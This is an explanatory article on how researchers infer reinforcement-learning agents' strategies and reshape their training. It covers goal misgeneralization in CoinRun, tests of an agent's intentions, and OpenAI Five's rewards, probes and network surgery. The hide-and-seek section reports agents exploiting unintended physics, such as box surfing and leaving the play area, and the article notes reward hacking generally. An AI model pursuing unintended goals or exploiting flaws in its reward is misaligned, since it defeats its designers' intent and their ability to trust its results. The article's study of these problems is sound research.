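# How people interpret the strategies of reinforcement-learning agents and intervene in their training

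## What a reinforcement-learning agent learns and what an observer can see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent's designers decide what counts as success and leave the agent to discover how to achieve it. Researchers have used the method to produce strong players of Go, Atari games and the team video game Dota 2, as well as controllers for robots. Training usually produces a neural network that can perform the task, but no description of its strategy. People who want to improve the agent, or to decide how far to trust it, therefore have to infer its strategy from what they can observe. They then work out what it cannot yet do and change its training so that it can learn to do it.

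### A game with a key, a door and an exit

A small invented game can introduce the vocabulary. A wall divides a grid of squares into two rooms. The agent starts in the left room, where a key lies on one of the squares. The wall has one locked door, and the exit is in the right room. An episode is one complete play of the game. It ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 100 steps, and then the game resets. Researchers train agents on very similar games. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes one in which the agent earns reward only for reaching the goal, not for the key or the door.

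At every step the agent receives an observation and then takes an action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, distinguishes an observation from the state, which is a complete description of the game at that moment. An observation may leave things out, such as whatever is behind the wall. In the invented game, the agent can move forward, turn left, turn right, or "use", which picks up the key or unlocks the door. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. It often gives each action a probability, so the same agent can act differently in the same position.

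The reward function gives the agent a number after each step: 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. Training makes the total as large as possible over time, and it usually counts later rewards for less. The discounted return from step t is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the quickest route takes ten actions. The first nine rewards are 0 and the tenth is 1, so the return from the start is 0.9⁹ × 1, or about 0.387. A route of twenty actions yields 0.9¹⁹, about 0.135. The designer never mentioned speed, yet the quick route is worth nearly three times as much as the slow one.

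A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy. For an agent that always takes the quickest route, the starting position has a value of 0.387. Once the door is unlocked and four moves remain, the value is 0.9³, or 0.729, even though the agent has not yet received any reward. Many training methods train a network (the critic) to estimate these values alongside the policy (the actor), and use the estimates to determine which actions to encourage.

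None of this helps an agent that has never reached the exit, because every return it has received is zero. It has to explore, which means trying actions whose value it does not yet know. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that a key and a door make this difficult because the pick-up action has an effect only in the few states where the agent stands correctly in front of the key, and the open action has an effect in only one state. An agent that chose among four actions at random would follow one particular ten-action route about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Less direct routes also reach the exit, so its chances of getting there are better than that, but early training can still be very slow.

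If a second player guarded the door, the designer could train the agent by self-play, against current or earlier copies of itself. Its opponents then improve as it does, so a habit an observer noted last week may have been a response to an opponent the agent no longer meets.

### Why a strategy is the observer's description

The trained policy is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. As the agent plays during training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the parameters to make actions with better returns more likely. Nobody enters the instruction "fetch the key, then open the door", and the reward function does not contain it, since it refers only to the exit. The trained network may play exactly as if it followed that instruction, and something inside it may even correspond to a plan, but nobody can read that plan by looking at the parameters.

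A strategy is therefore an observer's short description of a policy's play, and it is good to the extent that it predicts play not yet seen. Agreement with past games is too weak a test. Suppose the exit was in the top right corner in every training episode. After a thousand replays, one observer writes "it goes to the exit" and another writes "it goes to the top right corner". Both descriptions fit every replay, and both would fit another thousand games of the same kind, because they predict different play only when the exit is somewhere else.

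*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for situations where rival goals lead to different behavior. In one of its examples, the intended goal is to collect chests, each of which requires a key, while a rival goal also rewards collecting keys. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to similar play, because an agent pursuing either one will gather the keys and eventually use them. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that values keys makes long detours for keys it can never use. The number of games an observer has watched therefore matters less than whether the rival goals would have led to different play in any of them.

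Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did the equivalent of moving the exit in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. "It goes to the coin" was therefore an accurate description of the agent's behaviour only in the training games. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, although that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour in training.

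Two descriptions remained, "it moves right" and "it goes to the wall at the end". The researchers tested them by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through. This supports "it moves right", but another change to the game might show that this description only approximates a more accurate one.

### Regularity, ability and purpose

Someone who says "the agent fetches the key to open the door" is claiming that the agent regularly fetches the key, that it can fetch the key, and that it does so in order to open the door. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

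To show that an agent regularly behaves in some way, an observer needs counts over many games, the conditions in which the games took place, and something to compare the counts with. *CoinRun* (2023) tested an agent on levels with randomly placed coins and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of them. That figure alone doesn't show that the agent mostly looks for coins, because agents often run into coins that lie on their way. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the difference of 3.63 percentage points could be due simply to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one replay, the trained agent went past the coin and then jumped up and down indefinitely with the coin behind it.

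Ordinary play may not show everything an agent can do. An agent may never open the door because nothing requires it to, so the observer has to construct situations that do, vary the starting positions and count the successes. A skill is the ability to bring about a particular result reliably, so a single lucky success does not establish one. Failures are harder to interpret, because an agent that misses the coin may be unable to reach it or may be heading competently for something else.

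Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell incompetence from a different goal, and tried it in a small grid. They asked how probable the agent's path τ would be if it were heading for some goal, averaged over all the goals it might have:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Each R is a candidate reward function, one for every accessible square, and η_agt(R) is its probability before anyone has watched the agent. The researchers compared the result with the probability of the same path under rules that pursue no goal. For a policy that walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.067. The method makes the distinction precise, but the researchers note that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments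 and that sensible prior probabilities are hard to define. In most real games, observers have to rely on cruder signs, such as whether the agent died or got stuck.

Of all the claims people make about an agent, they make claims about its purpose most readily and with the least support. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), people watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake. Some inferred that it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that does not depend on such impressions. To find out whether an agent does X in order to get Y, an observer guarantees Y by other means and checks whether the agent still does X. In the invented game, the observer would start an episode with the door already open. An agent that had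 fetched the key to open the door should now walk straight through.

Watching an agent in training may not reveal what it has learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in testing. The agent needed only half of the keys in the test, but it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Collecting every key had been a good way to earn reward in training, so an observer of those games would have had good reason to say that the agent wanted keys in order to open chests.

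Ward and colleagues applied their test to the CoinRun agents. The agent from the standard training did not change course when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its run to the right. They contrast it with an agent from more varied training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins throughout the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect them anywhere. Such an agent stops travelling to the end once the coin is within reach, so under the test it intends to get the coin.

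The test can miss an intention when an agent acts for several reasons together, because guaranteeing one of them may not change its behaviour. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination of reasons is infeasible in practice. Their proof that behaviour reveals intention also assumes that the agent responds optimally to every change in its surroundings, which trained networks seldom do. For example, an agent that had never seen an open door might still go for the key when the door is open, because the situation is unfamiliar. It would therefore help to let the agent experience open doors before drawing a conclusion.

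### What observers have to work with, and what they can change

Most hypotheses begin with replays, the full records of games, which show what happened and in what order. Statistics over many games show how typical a striking replay is. Deliberate tests, such as moving the coin or making the wall permeable, create situations that rarely or never arise in ordinary play. Finally, observers can examine the network's internal activity. Langosco and colleagues did this by comparing the critic's value estimates across 950 images from CoinRun, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This only partly supported the conclusion drawn from the agent's behaviour. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, while the policy took the agent past it, so an observer who looked only at the critic would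 have predicted the wrong behaviour.

The reward is the most obvious thing to change. A designer could add a small reward for picking up the key. This is a form of reward shaping, which can speed up learning but may teach the agent the wrong lesson. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that engineers usually control the design of the whole task, not just the reward. They can also change the environment's rules, levels, starting positions and opponents, or have people rate the agent's behaviour or demonstrate better play.

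They can also change what the agent observes and which actions it has. Published key-and-door games differ in both. *Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) gives its agent a view of 7 by 7 squares and separate actions for picking up, dropping and toggling, while *Improving Regret Approximation* gives its agent a view of 5 by 5 and a single "use" action. The second game also shows the agent whether it holds the key. Without that input, a policy with no memory could not behave differently before and after picking up the key, whatever the reward.

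Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, measured how much such choices matter in simulated robotics. They took tasks that engineers had already adapted for learning, undid one adaptation at a time, retrained, and scored every policy in the unadapted task. A robot hand that scored 38,777 with all the adaptations scored 0 with sparse reward and 2,114 with raw observations. A simulated humanoid that scored 7,554 with all the adaptations lost less than a third of its score with sparse reward, but scored 0 with raw observations. An observer who sees an agent fail therefore cannot assume that the reward caused the failure.

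### Observing, diagnosing, changing and testing again

These pieces form a cycle. Suppose that replays of the invented game show an agent wandering around the left room until time runs out. It may be unable to pick up the key, or it may pick up the key and not know what to do at the door. The observer starts 100 episodes with the agent already holding the key, and the agent opens the door in 3 of them. The observer concludes that the agent hasn't learned to unlock the door, though it may lack other skills too. The designer then trains the agent further, starting some episodes right beside the door, and tests it again from the original starting position.

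Park and colleagues describe the same loop formally. If f_k is the k-th version of the designer's modifications and π_k the policy that training produces under them, then

f_{k+1} = H(f_k, J(π_k; E_test))

J is the policy's performance in the test environment E_test, and H is the human who studies the result and thinks of the next modification. The test environment is the original task without the modifications. If an agent opens the door whenever it starts beside it, it has learned the easier task, but the designer still has to test whether it can play the original game. The paper also recommends using different situations to guide the redesign and to measure the result, because a designer who keeps tuning on the same few levels will eventually fit the design to those levels and little else.

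OpenAI worked this way on OpenAI Five, its agent for Dota 2, and games suit the method well. Their scores make it easy to compare two versions of an agent, although a score can mislead when an agent finds an unintended way to raise it. Exact replays let several people examine the same decision. The freedom to restart is perhaps the greatest advantage, because an observer can return to one position many times and change a single detail. These advantages are much weaker when training a physical robot. Park and colleagues note that somebody often has to watch the robot for safety, guard against reward hacking and carry out resets, while the algorithm takes a long time to find any useful behaviour.

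## How OpenAI watched and changed its Dota 2 agent

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, from June 2018 to April 2019. In the last month, the agent became the first AI system to beat the reigning world champions of an esport. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company built it. The paper dates the major changes and reports that some failed or may have been unnecessary, so readers can follow a single agent through many rounds of observation, diagnosis and change.

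### The game and the training run

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Towers guard the three paths, called lanes, that connect the bases. Weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps march along the lanes towards the enemy. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience, largely from killing creeps and enemy heroes. A team sees only what is near its own units and buildings.

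A game usually lasts about 45 minutes. The agent acted 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times a game. At each step it received about 16,000 values describing information a human player could have obtained, and it chose among thousands of possible actions. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network had about 159 million parameters and a memory, the hidden state, which it carried from step to step. OpenAI supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items that let a player control several units at once.

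The agent learned by self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older versions, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies the current version no longer used. According to OpenAI, it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota by April 2019.

In August 2018 the agent won two out of three games against a team of very strong players, most of them former professionals. Later that month it lost both its games at The International, the sport's annual championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

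A win over one team did not show how the agent would cope with unusual play, so OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. It played 3,193 teams in 7,257 games, winning 99.4% of the games and losing 42. However, OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins, and people abandoned 3,140 games, some before play had begun. Without those games, the agent won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0%. Only 29 teams beat the agent, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team was responsible for 10 of the 42 losses. That team may have found a weakness that doesn't show in the overall win rate.

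### What players noticed about its style

In June 2018, shortly before the main run began, OpenAI (2018) described an earlier version of the agent that had started to beat amateur teams. It repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's safe lane, and it grouped its heroes early to attack towers. It also gave plenty of early gold and experience to support heroes, who usually leave those resources to their teammates. The professional commentator Blitz, who had played against it, said it felt like "five selfless players", but he rated its last-hitting (landing the final blow on a creep to earn its gold) at about the median for Dota players.

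Berner and colleagues collected similar comments over the main run. Early in training, the agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. It either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and couldn't recover, often losing after more than 45 minutes. Later it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and avoided fights when it was behind. The final agent still differed from human players. It moved heroes between areas of the map much more often, attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk seemed worth taking, and readily used abilities that people tend to save for a better opportunity.

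The agent's aggressive style turned out to depend on a rule of the game. In normal Dota, a team shares one courier, a unit that carries items from the shop and can be killed by the enemy. In the matches before The International, each hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to the extra couriers, which kept delivering healing items so that the heroes could go on attacking instead of retreating. An observer could fairly have said that the agent played aggressively in those games, but not that it would do so under any rules. OpenAI switched to the normal courier rule only days before the championship, but did not think the switch explained the two defeats.

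An observer could also mistake quick reactions for good strategy. The June 2018 version reacted in 80 milliseconds on average, faster than people can. The final version took 217 milliseconds, while people typically take about 250 to respond to something they see, so reaction speed contributed less to its wins over OG than it might have to earlier versions' wins.

Berner and colleagues warn that the agent's style of play is hard to analyse rigorously. They summarise what people said about it but give no counts of how often the agent fought, retreated or moved between lanes. They also say that the shaped reward probably influenced the style, so the reward is the natural place to look for an explanation.

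### The reward behind the style

If an agent receives a reward only at the end of a game, it has to work out which of some 20,000 actions contributed to the result. OpenAI made this easier by also rewarding things that players generally agree are good. Team members chose the weights at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of Dota, and made only minor changes afterwards. These were some of the main ones:

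| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its carrier | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gained it |
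| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero that gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |

Some of these numbers are misleading on their own. A kill also earns the agent reward through the gold and experience it brings, so the −0.6 only reduces the total. The listed reward for a barracks is larger than the one for winning, but it shrinks as the game goes on. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. After 30 minutes the factor is 0.6³, or 0.216, so a barracks is worth about 1.3 and a win is still worth 5. Heroes are much more powerful late in the game, so without this correction the late stages would have produced most of the reward and the agent would have learned little about the early ones.

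OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. In self-play, both teams might otherwise have learned to collect rewards side by side without fighting.

A further adjustment determined how far the heroes shared their rewards. OpenAI called it team spirit and wrote it as τ:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Here ρ_i is the reward hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, and r_i is the reward hero i finally receives. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. If τ is 0, that hero keeps the whole reward. If τ is 0.5, it receives 0.6 and each teammate receives 0.1. If τ is 1, all five receive 0.2.

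Winning is a team result, so OpenAI ultimately wanted team spirit (τ) to be 1. But early in training, full sharing makes it hard for a hero to learn from its own actions, because most of its reward depends on what four others did. Berner and colleagues compared several values of τ in short training runs. They measured progress with TrueSkill, a rating where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. Agents with a τ of 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125. At ratings of 150 to 175, a τ of 0.5 did best. In the main run, OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1. The researchers expected 1 to be best in late training but did not test this.

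Team spirit may explain the selflessness that Blitz noticed, since a hero that shares its reward loses little by leaving gold to a teammate. But no experiment compared how agents with different values of τ played.

OpenAI came closest to testing how the reward affected the agent's style when it trained another agent on wins and losses alone. This agent learned much more slowly than the one with the shaped reward, but it reached a rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program with hand-written rules. Berner and colleagues watched its games and thought that it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end, even without the extra rewards. The differences in play may not come only from the reward, because this agent also counted rewards over a horizon of an hour, while the other used three minutes.

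OpenAI's agent was beating good human players even while its reward function had a bug. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that it had found the bug, which gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25.

### Reading predictions from the network

When the agent attacked a tower, the researchers wanted to know whether it had planned to destroy the tower or was just doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. A replay often fits both interpretations, so they trained small networks, called probes, to predict future events from the agent's hidden state. One estimated the probability of winning. Others predicted whether each hero would soon help destroy each enemy building. Training the building predictors did not change the agent's network, but training the win predictor changed it very slightly.

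These predictors were awkward to train because the system learned from segments of about 30 seconds, and most segments ended before either team had won. If a segment contained the end of the game, the label was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Otherwise, the researchers used the predictor's own estimate at the end of the segment as the label for everything earlier in that segment. Over many games, information about the result could then pass from later segments to earlier ones, much as it does when a critic learns to estimate values.

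For buildings, the label also depended on how soon the event would happen. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019), the label was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each step further back. One minute is 450 steps, so an attack that was certain to succeed in a minute had a label of about 0.61. A prediction of 0.61 could also mean that an attack had a 61% chance of succeeding immediately. A rise in the prediction is therefore informative, but the exact value is not a probability.

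In the first game against OG, two of the agent's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked a tower in the bottom lane. The prediction that they would help destroy it rose, then fell back to zero when enemy heroes arrived and chased them off. The agent's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later without them. In another attack, all five heroes were hitting a tower in the middle lane when a few defenders appeared. Most of the attackers chased the defenders away from the tower, and the predictions for those heroes dropped. The predictions dropped even though both towers fell, so they followed what each hero was going to do and not simply whether the tower was about to fall.

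Raiman and colleagues found longer sequences in the two games. In the first, the predictors indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map. After 55 seconds, the team was about to destroy those towers, and the predictions also included towers inside the enemy base. The team attacked the base towers 29 seconds later. In the second game, the predictions had extended to a tower at the enemy base, but after a defender arrived, they no longer indicated that the attack would continue.

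They also tested the predictors on 1,000 games of self-play, using hidden states from different stages of training. Predictions of the agent's own attacks were best at about version 10,000 of the network, while predictions of enemy attacks kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000. The researchers concluded that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The hidden state must contain information that lets a small network predict an attack, but that information might be only the heroes' positions and the strength of nearby enemies. A good commentator can forecast an attack from those facts without knowing anyone's plan, and would also revise the forecast when defenders arrived. Some predictions were also wrong. In one scene, the predictor indicated that a hero was about to die, but the hero narrowly escaped.

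OpenAI used the win predictor to choose heroes, which nobody had intended when it was added. Before a normal game of Dota, the teams take turns choosing heroes. The agent had trained only with random line-ups, but its estimate at the start of a game amounted to a judgement of the two line-ups, so OpenAI computed it for every possible pairing and used the results to choose. In a match in August 2018, the predictor gave the agent a 95% chance of winning the first game after the heroes were chosen, while human observers thought the teams were about even (OpenAI, 2018). The agent won in under 22 minutes. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave it a bad line-up. The predictor gave it a 2.9% chance of winning, and it lost. These few games cannot show that the percentages were accurate, but in the first one the predictor was more informative than the observers' impression.

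The predictor could also point to a missing skill. It gave a low value to Earthshaker, a hero that human players rate more highly. Berner and colleagues explain that the agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, one of Earthshaker's abilities. The low value was reasonable for Earthshaker when this agent played it, but it didn't show that the hero is weak in general.

### Why the agent ignored Roshan and stayed in one group

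Roshan is a powerful creature that stays at a fixed place on the map. The team that kills it gets the Aegis, so strong human teams plan for it. OpenAI excluded Roshan from its first matches. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* quotes the company as saying that many people had pointed out that including Roshan was important.

Once Roshan was in the game, the agent did not learn to attack it. Berner and colleagues attributed this to early training, when the agent's heroes were so weak that every approach to Roshan ended badly and they learned to stay away. Later the heroes were strong enough, but they no longer tried. More training of the same kind would not have helped much, and neither would a larger reward for the Aegis, because the agent would not have collected it.

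OpenAI changed the environment instead. In each training game, it set Roshan's health to a random value between zero and the normal level. In some games even weak heroes could kill the creature, so the agent could learn that doing so was worthwhile. The agent's observations included Roshan's maximum health, so it could tell an easy target from a dangerous one. The change closely matches the problem OpenAI had identified, but the researchers don't report how often the agent killed Roshan before and after it, so its effect is unknown.

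The agent's second habit was to move its five heroes along a single lane as a group and fight whoever came their way. Berner and colleagues considered this a local optimum, a strategy that is better than its close variants but worse than some quite different one. The group won fights and collected rewards quickly, but it left the gold and experience in the other two lanes uncollected. A single hero that left the group would probably have done worse, which made the habit hard to unlearn through small changes.

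Here OpenAI changed both the environment and the reward. At the start of each training game, it assigned every hero at random to one or more lanes. Until a randomly chosen time in the game, a hero lost 0.15 of reward for every second it spent outside its lanes. Before the other adjustments, the penalty for 34 seconds in the wrong lane exceeded the reward of 5 for winning.

The researchers later trained agents with and without the lane assignments, found little difference, and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. The comparison probably covered only early training, as most of the project's comparisons did, so the assignments might still have helped later. But the agent may well have learned to spread out without them. Moving as a group was a fault only when the agent did it all the time, since OpenAI listed the five-hero push, in which the whole team attacks together,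 among the advanced strategies that its agents learned with more training.

Something similar had happened with creep blocking, in which a hero stands in the way of its own creeps to slow them down. OpenAI first taught this to a one-against-one agent with a special reward. Then a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and when he came back, it had learned to block creeps without that reward. The observers had been right that the first agent lacked the skill, but an agent could learn it without their help.

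Other failures had nothing to do with the reward. An early version walked out of areas where an enemy ability was raining down projectiles, but it did not avoid walking into them. Human players see these areas on the screen, but the agent's observations did not include them, so it could react only once its health was falling. Another version placed its wards, which reveal part of the map, apparently in whatever direction it was walking. The network used a single output to choose where to walk and where to put a ward, and OpenAI suspected that walking, the far more common task, had dominated what that output learned. The engineers split the output into two identical copies, which could then develop separately.

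### Changing the agent without starting again

Most of these changes would normally have required OpenAI to train a new agent from scratch. A network that receives 16,000 values cannot accept a few more, because it has no parameters for them. Starting again would have taken months each time, so the team developed methods, which it called surgery, to transfer what the old network had learned to a new one.

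The basic requirement is that the new network should play exactly as the old one did:

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

where π is the old policy and π̂ the new one, which may have more parameters. If OpenAI added a new input, such as the time until certain creatures would appear, it set the parameters that connected this input to the rest of the network to zero. The new network then ignored the input at first and played as before. Further training could move those parameters away from zero if the information was useful. In that case the two policies receive different observations, so the requirement becomes that they act identically in the same state of the game.

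OpenAI carried out more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months. One of them doubled the size of the network's memory. This could not be done exactly, so the engineers gave the new parameters random values small enough not to weaken the agent noticeably. Surgery also let them test features that matter only to a strong player, which they could not have tested on an agent that was still learning the basics. When the makers of Dota 2 released a new version, OpenAI was able to switch to it eight days before the match against OG.

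Keeping the policy identical is not enough when a change alters the game itself. Buyback lets a player pay gold to bring a dead hero back at once. Hand-written rules originally decided when the agent would use it, and in December 2018 OpenAI handed the decision to the network. In the first attempt, the network took over all buyback decisions immediately and made worse ones than the rules had. Because the agent trained against itself, its teammates and opponents all misused buyback too. It adapted its whole strategy to those games, and its overall skill fell sharply. OpenAI then gave the network control of buyback in a share of training games that rose slowly from none to all. If the agent's rating dropped along the way, the engineers went back and tried again more slowly.

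Until the end of the project, hand-written rules rather than the network decided which items the heroes bought, which abilities they improved, which items they kept ready for use, and what the courier did. The agent's choice of items in the match against OG was therefore its programmers' work, not a strategy it had learned. In training, OpenAI randomly varied the purchases and ability choices so that the agent would also face opponents who chose differently.

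People also adjusted the learning algorithm's settings during the run, and not always well. In the days before The International, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters, in the hope of a sudden improvement. Berner and colleagues concluded that human intuition is a poor guide to such settings, especially under time pressure.

While investigating a surgery that had gone wrong, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. The researchers could not explain why zero was a good value. They suspected that training had not found this change because the algorithm optimized only the shaped reward, which was about the same for both agents.

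### Training a second agent from the beginning

After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, to assess the benefits and drawbacks of surgery. Rerun started from scratch in May 2019 and used the final environment, network design and set of observations throughout, so it needed no surgery. The team also simplified the training schedule and changed only four of the algorithm's settings during training.

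Training Rerun took two months and about 150 PFlops/s-days of computation, compared with about 770 for the first agent, OpenAI Five, by the time of its match with OG. One PFlops/s-day is the computation done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

The first agent had levelled off at a lower level of skill, which suggests that repeated surgery did lasting harm to its performance, although the researchers did not establish how. They still thought the method had been worth using. If they had spent two months retraining after each of about twenty major changes, the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they acknowledge that in practice they would have made fewer changes.

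Rerun depended on the preceding ten months of watching and adjusting. Its environment contained Roshan with random health, its network had separate outputs for walking and placing wards, and its training schedule reflected what had worked before. OpenAI could not have trained Rerun first, because the team learned what to build by training its predecessor. The figure of 150 PFlops/s-days is the compute needed to train such an agent when the developers already know how.

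Even then, Divine Rapier, an item that OpenAI Five had coped with since November 2018, caused problems in Rerun. A hero drops the item when it dies, and any friend or enemy can pick it up. The Rerun agents began to use it and then became weaker against reference opponents. When OpenAI repeated the training without Rapiers, the agent continued to improve. Berner and colleagues suspect that the order of events made the difference. The first agent did not meet the item until team spirit had reached 1, whereas Rerun had it from the start, when team spirit was 0.3. An item that can change hands may make the rewards so variable that the agent cannot learn to estimate them reliably. The engineers had added features to the first run in whatever order was convenient, without intending a curriculum, and had no reason to think the order mattered until they trained an agent without that order.

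## What people infer from watching an agent play

Another OpenAI team reported counts of how its agents behaved, which Berner and colleagues did not do for the Dota agent. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek, a much simpler game than Dota, in a simulated physical world. They identified six phases of strategy and counter-strategy by watching the games and tracking what happened to the objects in them.

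### Six phases of hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, so the hiders have time to prepare. At each step after that, the hiders get a reward of 1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. An agent that goes too far outside the area gets a penalty of 10. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

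The agents learned by self-play, and their play changed as training went on:

| Phase | What the agents learned to do | Approximate start, in millions of games |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | 0 |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | 25 |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 |
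| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | 110 |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later than 380 |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last phase, since it seemed to leave the seekers without a tool. The seekers then learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and travel on top of it. This works because the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when it is off the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. Nobody had intended boxes to work as vehicles, but the seekers' reward depended only on seeing the hiders. Some hiders also exploited the design, using boxes as a shield while they left the area altogether.

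In a related game, hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from the seekers. The researchers expected a large fort around the food, but the hiders surprised them again by using the preparation period to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. Anyone who watches a replay can see why this works.

Baker and colleagues tracked the phases over hundreds of millions of games by recording how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, with separate figures for the preparation period. When the hiders began to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. When the seekers began to use ramps, the ramps moved more in the rest of the game. Box surfing produced only a slight rise in box movement after preparation, and the defence against it raised the number of boxes locked during preparation. The timings are approximate, as the paper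 puts ramp defence at about 110 million games in one place and at 132.3 million in another.

The researchers acknowledge that such figures can be ambiguous. Their measure of movement omits direction, so a seeker riding a box towards a fort and a seeker dragging one away from it could produce the same number. Reward was no better a guide, as the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all.

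Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The researchers took this as a sign that the hiders divided the work, but three hiders that ignored one another would probably also lock more boxes than one. A replay from a simpler version of the game is better evidence of coordination, because it shows one hider passing a box to its teammate.

The phases describe what these agents did in this environment, and hide-and-seek does not always lead to them. When the researchers removed the walls and let one hider play one seeker, only two phases appeared. The hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields, but never built a fort.

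### Testing the agents outside hide-and-seek

An observer who saw the hide-and-seek agents build one fort after another might well say that they had learned to build. Baker and colleagues tested such claims with five other tasks that used the same objects and actions. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had first learned to explore by being rewarded for reaching situations they had seldom visited.

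| Task | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind a wall and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the agents that had learned to explore |
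| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Learned slightly more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, but reached the same reward |

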